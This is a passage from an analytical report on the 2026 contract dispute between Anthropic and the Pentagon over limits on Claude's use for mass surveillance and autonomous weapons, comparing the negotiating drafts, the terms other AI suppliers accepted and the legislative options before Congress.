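Amodei replied the next day, explaining in detail the guardrails he wanted. He wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected Amodei's distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, saying the military doesn't make one. The two do overlap, since a system that shoots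 down drones over a base can also protect an advancing army. But the distinction still matters for safety, because a model that misjudges an incoming missile is usually less likely to kill civilians than one that misidentifies people on the ground.

By mid-February, the legal drafting was also causing problems. In a 15 February email included in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei told Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost". The same day, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was considering ending the relationship and was pressing four leading AI companies to accept "all lawful purposes".

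The Pentagon sent new language shortly before Hegseth's deadline. Amodei answered that it seemed to "completely remove our redlines". According to The Decoder, a technology news site summarizing a report in the Atlantic, Trump told Hegseth on the morning of 27 February that his post was ready, and the two sides were still talking when he published it that afternoon. If so, the negotiators had little chance of changing the outcome that day.

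The talks continued anyway. In the "very close" email of 4 March, Michael also thanked Amodei for being fast with his last draft and said he hoped the new version would work because he was "running out of time". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported the renewed contact on 5 March. Within days Michael said publicly that there were no negotiations, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

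Michael's finances also drew criticism. The Next Web noted that he had held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor that the Pentagon was also courting. His xAI stock is a fair reason to ask whether he should have led the talks, but it explains little about why they failed, because Hegseth had already set the central demand.

### How far apart the drafts were

| Subject | Pentagon | Anthropic | What remained in dispute |
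|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Any use the law permits, by the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors | The same, except for two uses | Whether the contract could contain any exception |
| Autonomous weapons | Commanders decide, within the law | No lethal autonomous warfare with current models, but missile defense allowed | Who decides when a model is reliable enough |
| Surveillance | Existing law sets the limit | No mass surveillance of Americans | Whether Claude could analyze large sets of data about Americans that the government had acquired lawfully |

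Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over only a few forbidden uses. By January, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

The surveillance dispute seems to have centered on one phrase. Parameter, a minor news site, reported that the agreement collapsed when military officials demanded the removal of language preventing "analysis of bulk acquired data". The source is weak, but the detail fits Amodei's complaints about the Pentagon's draft. Without that language, a general ban on mass surveillance might not cover the activity that worried him most, because an office that buys existing records could say it is not conducting surveillance.

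The two sides considered a workaround for weapons of running Claude in the cloud. The Decoder reported that Anthropic rejected it. A contract could easily have required keeping the model out of the weapon itself, but a model on a distant server can still choose a target and send the coordinates to a drone, so that requirement wouldn't ensure that a person makes the decision.

So Michael could have been right that the drafts were very close, even if the two sides disagreed as deeply as ever. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei also believed the sides had been very close to a deal, and were urging both to resume talks quietly. But it described Hegseth's bottom line as "all lawful uses", so he might still have rejected an agreement that satisfied the negotiators.

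### Contact after the August ruling

No public offer, refusal or mediation over the two restrictions is known from between 27 August and early December. Anthropic welcomed Lin's ruling and made a general promise to work productively with the government. Michael talked in September about the court cases and the move to other models, and Vincent wrote that the two sides were "hashing it out in court". In October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, its next known move against the Pentagon.

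Anthropic did talk to the administration about other things, including export controls, Mythos and the White House Accord. Michael may have had a chance to speak to the company's representatives at the Accord meeting on 3 December, but nobody has reported that the restrictions came up.

Official silence in the autumn is weak evidence that there were no private talks. Outsiders learned of Michael's 4 March email only because Anthropic put it in a court filing, and soon after sending it, Michael had denied that there were negotiations.

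A better reason to doubt that secret talks were under way is that the Pentagon needed them less. In March it was using Claude in the war with Iran, and some officials privately wanted to keep Claude for fighting and cyber defense. By October other models had taken over the main work, and parts of the government had obtained Mythos although the contract dispute was unresolved.

### Who should set the limits

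The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic authority. Congress writes the laws and the President answers to voters, but nobody elects a supplier's chief executive. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let any company dictate its operational decisions (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). Michael made the same argument about surveillance, writing that the Pentagon would not let a "BigTech company decide Americans' civil liberties" (McIntyre, *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails*). A company that protects privacy now can change its policy later, and citizens can't vote it out.

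Another argument is that vague contract terms are hard to apply. An officer who wants to search social media after a threat to a base has to know whether the search counts as "mass surveillance". If the contract doesn't make this clear, the officer must ask a lawyer or the supplier, or abandon the search. The problem grows when the Pentagon uses models from several companies, each with its own terms, inside software that passes through several contractors.

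Parnell also wrote that the Pentagon had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Stealth Edit Watch, a website that keeps copies of news stories, preserves the post. If the Pentagon will never do these things, its refusal to sign a ban on them is harder to understand. Its best argument is that a contract term would give Anthropic a say in how the ban is interpreted. Anthropic could then claim that a particular operation had breached the term, and perhaps withhold the next model during the dispute.

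Anthropic can answer that officials could withdraw an assurance whenever they want. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, pointed out that the Pentagon could change its policies to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance systems. Military lawyers' advice also partly determines what counts as lawful, and PBS reported that the Pentagon had taken steps to change the culture among those lawyers.

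Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability. In Anthropic's 26 February statement, Amodei defended partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical", but said current models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on research to improve them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic compared the problem to self-driving cars, which are already safer than human drivers in some conditions. Combat drones might likewise become more precise than human operators.

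This objection is the easier of the two to negotiate because it could stop applying as models improve. Its weakness is that the Pentagon can test a complete weapon, while Anthropic can test only the model inside it, and the Pentagon has every reason to avoid a weapon that fires on its own troops. Anthropic could publish what it knows about Claude's errors and leave the decision to commanders. But a military that is losing a battle may accept an error rate that no manufacturer would want to be responsible for, and Anthropic knows more than any customer about how its models fail. O'Brien's report quoted a former general who took the company's concern seriously and said "they're not trying to play cute here".

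Amodei's objection to surveillance will grow stronger as models improve, at least until the law changes. His example, according to the technology site 3DTested, was that the government can buy records of a person's browsing and movements without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, and until recently nobody had the staff to combine them for millions of people, but AI can do it cheaply.

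The Pentagon can reply that Congress knows about these purchases, since the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict them in 2024 and the Senate did not take it up. It can also say, correctly, that Anthropic is seeking by contract a restriction that its side could not get through Congress. But a seller may refuse business even when no law requires it to.

Anthropic also told the court that dropping the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values", which suggests that its case for them was not purely technical. If Michael believed that values were the real obstacle, he had little reason to expect any test result to satisfy the company.

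### What other suppliers accepted

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was similar to those with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four companies promised to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises. The documents for all four mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

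Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this close cooperation casts some doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. The cooperation shows that Anthropic had no general objection to military work, but it doesn't contradict the company's position on weapons, because Amodei supported partial autonomy and not every autonomous system is a weapon.

The companies' terms diverged when the Pentagon wanted to extend the agreements to classified networks.

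| Company | General rule | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Any lawful use | The company says its agreement bars mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions |
| Google | "Lawful operational use", under a deal announced in May | No oversight section in the contract papers released by September |
| xAI, later part of SpaceX | All lawful purposes, then "lawful operational use" | No oversight section in the contract papers released by September |
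| Anthropic | All lawful uses except two, which the Pentagon refused | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |

The missing oversight sections are weak evidence that Google and xAI negotiated no safeguards, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts. It had received only OpenAI's, dated 27 February, which has a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely.

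The May announcement covered eight companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and their terms may have differed. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* said the others had presumably accepted the same terms as OpenAI. However, a Pentagon official said that some of the companies had active contracts while others had only made agreements, the Miami Herald reported. One supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026).

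OpenAI's stated limits look much like the ones that got Anthropic excluded, and OpenAI even said that its contract had "better guarantees" than Anthropic's original one, according to Deseret News (2026). OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" rule, Fortune (2026) reported, and described its safeguards within it, whereas Anthropic wanted exceptions. This difference is the most likely reason the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms, since it could sign them without conceding that a supplier may forbid something lawful. Amodei gave a harsher explanation in his leaked memo to staff, calling OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". Outsiders can't judge who is right while the oversight section remains secret.

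Two other documents suggest that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to make its model refuse military requests less often. OpenAI and the Pentagon told The Intercept that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. The drafts still indicate that the Pentagon worried about refusals from suppliers it had not accused of hostility.

### One surveillance request under three sets of terms

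Suppose a Pentagon counterintelligence office thinks foreign spies are watching a naval base. It buys a year of phone location and browsing records for the three million people who live nearby, most of them Americans. It asks an AI model to combine the records into a profile of each person and flag anyone whose habits look suspicious.

Anthropic's terms would forbid this because the office, despite its legitimate purpose, would have to profile an entire population. The phrase about bulk acquired data would leave little room for argument. The terms would be hard to enforce, since Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude and would probably learn of a violation only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

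Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon's lawyers would decide whether the project could go ahead. They might block it, since the Pentagon's rules limit what its intelligence offices may collect and keep about Americans. But if they concluded that the office could buy the records without a warrant and had a proper intelligence purpose, the contract would not prevent it. Parnell's assurance might not prevent it either, because officials could regard the project as commercial data analysis and still say that they do not conduct mass surveillance.

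OpenAI's terms are harder to apply. Its stated ban on mass domestic surveillance seems to cover the project, and in early March the company announced additional wording against deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The office could reply that it was looking for foreign agents and examined Americans only to rule them out. A sensible reader would probably reject that argument, since the office would deliberately build a profile of each resident, but the public doesn't know who would settle the dispute under the contract. OpenAI does have one advantage over Anthropic, which is that its February contract provides for company engineers to work inside military units, where they might notice a project like this one.

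If the office instead had a warrant for one suspect's phone records and wanted help finding that person's contacts, all three sets of terms would probably allow it.

### How the January memo limits a deal

Hegseth's memo of 9 January put the clause in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". According to ASIS International, officials had 180 days to add the wording to the Pentagon's AI contracts, which gave them until 8 July. Since then, a contract with Anthropic's two exceptions would have broken Pentagon policy as well as Hegseth's public promise that his position "will never waver".

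The memo is not a law, and Hegseth could amend it or approve an exception whenever he liked. Doing so would be costly, because companies that had accepted the clause could ask for exceptions too. An agreement would be easier for him to accept if it left the clause in place, and there are a few ways to attempt that:

- **A shared reading of the law.** Anthropic could accept the clause if the Pentagon stated in the contract that it would not analyze purchased data about Americans in bulk. This resembles OpenAI's approach, but the Pentagon would have to concede the point on which it reportedly refused to yield in February.
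- **Tests for weapons.** The two sides could agree on how reliable Claude must be before it controls a weapon, with the Pentagon running the tests. Anthropic's offer of joint research points in this direction. Until Claude passed, though, the agreement would still forbid a lawful use.
- **Limits inside the model.** Anthropic could sign the clause and train Claude to refuse the two uses. Since September this has looked like the worst option, because the D.C. Circuit majority held that training a model to refuse tasks can make its developer a supply chain risk.

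Even a narrower contract would have to include the clause, because the memo applies to every contract for AI services. For example, Anthropic would have to accept it to provide Mythos only for cyber defense, where neither restriction matters much. Hegseth would also need to lift the Section 4713 designation or make an exception to it.

### What Congress could settle

Congress could narrow the "all lawful uses" clause without changing any contract. If it banned a particular use of AI, the clause would no longer cover that use for any supplier. The Pentagon could keep its principle that the law sets the limits, and Anthropic would get a limit that a future Secretary could not remove alone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in February that with such rules in place, Anthropic would "likely be far more comfortable selling its systems to the military", according to ASIS International.

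Senators from both parties saw a need for legislation. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for binding rules on AI in national security, PBS reported. Thom Tillis, a Republican, said Congress needed to weigh in on a tool that could lead to mass surveillance, according to McIntyre.

The obvious place to put safeguards into law is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly bill that sets military policy. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026). By 15 October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree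 on one text, which they usually do in December. In October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the bill.

Even strong rules on autonomous weapons would probably settle only half of the dispute. They would not stop the counterintelligence office from buying location records unless Congress also dealt with commercial data. Such laws often let the Secretary waive a restriction for national security reasons, and a broad waiver would return the decision to Hegseth. New limits on the Pentagon's use of AI also would not cancel the designation or require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

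The provision in the defense appropriation bill that came up around the July hearing would, if enacted, let Anthropic refuse the clause without risking a supply chain risk designation for doing so, but the Pentagon could still turn the company away for refusing.
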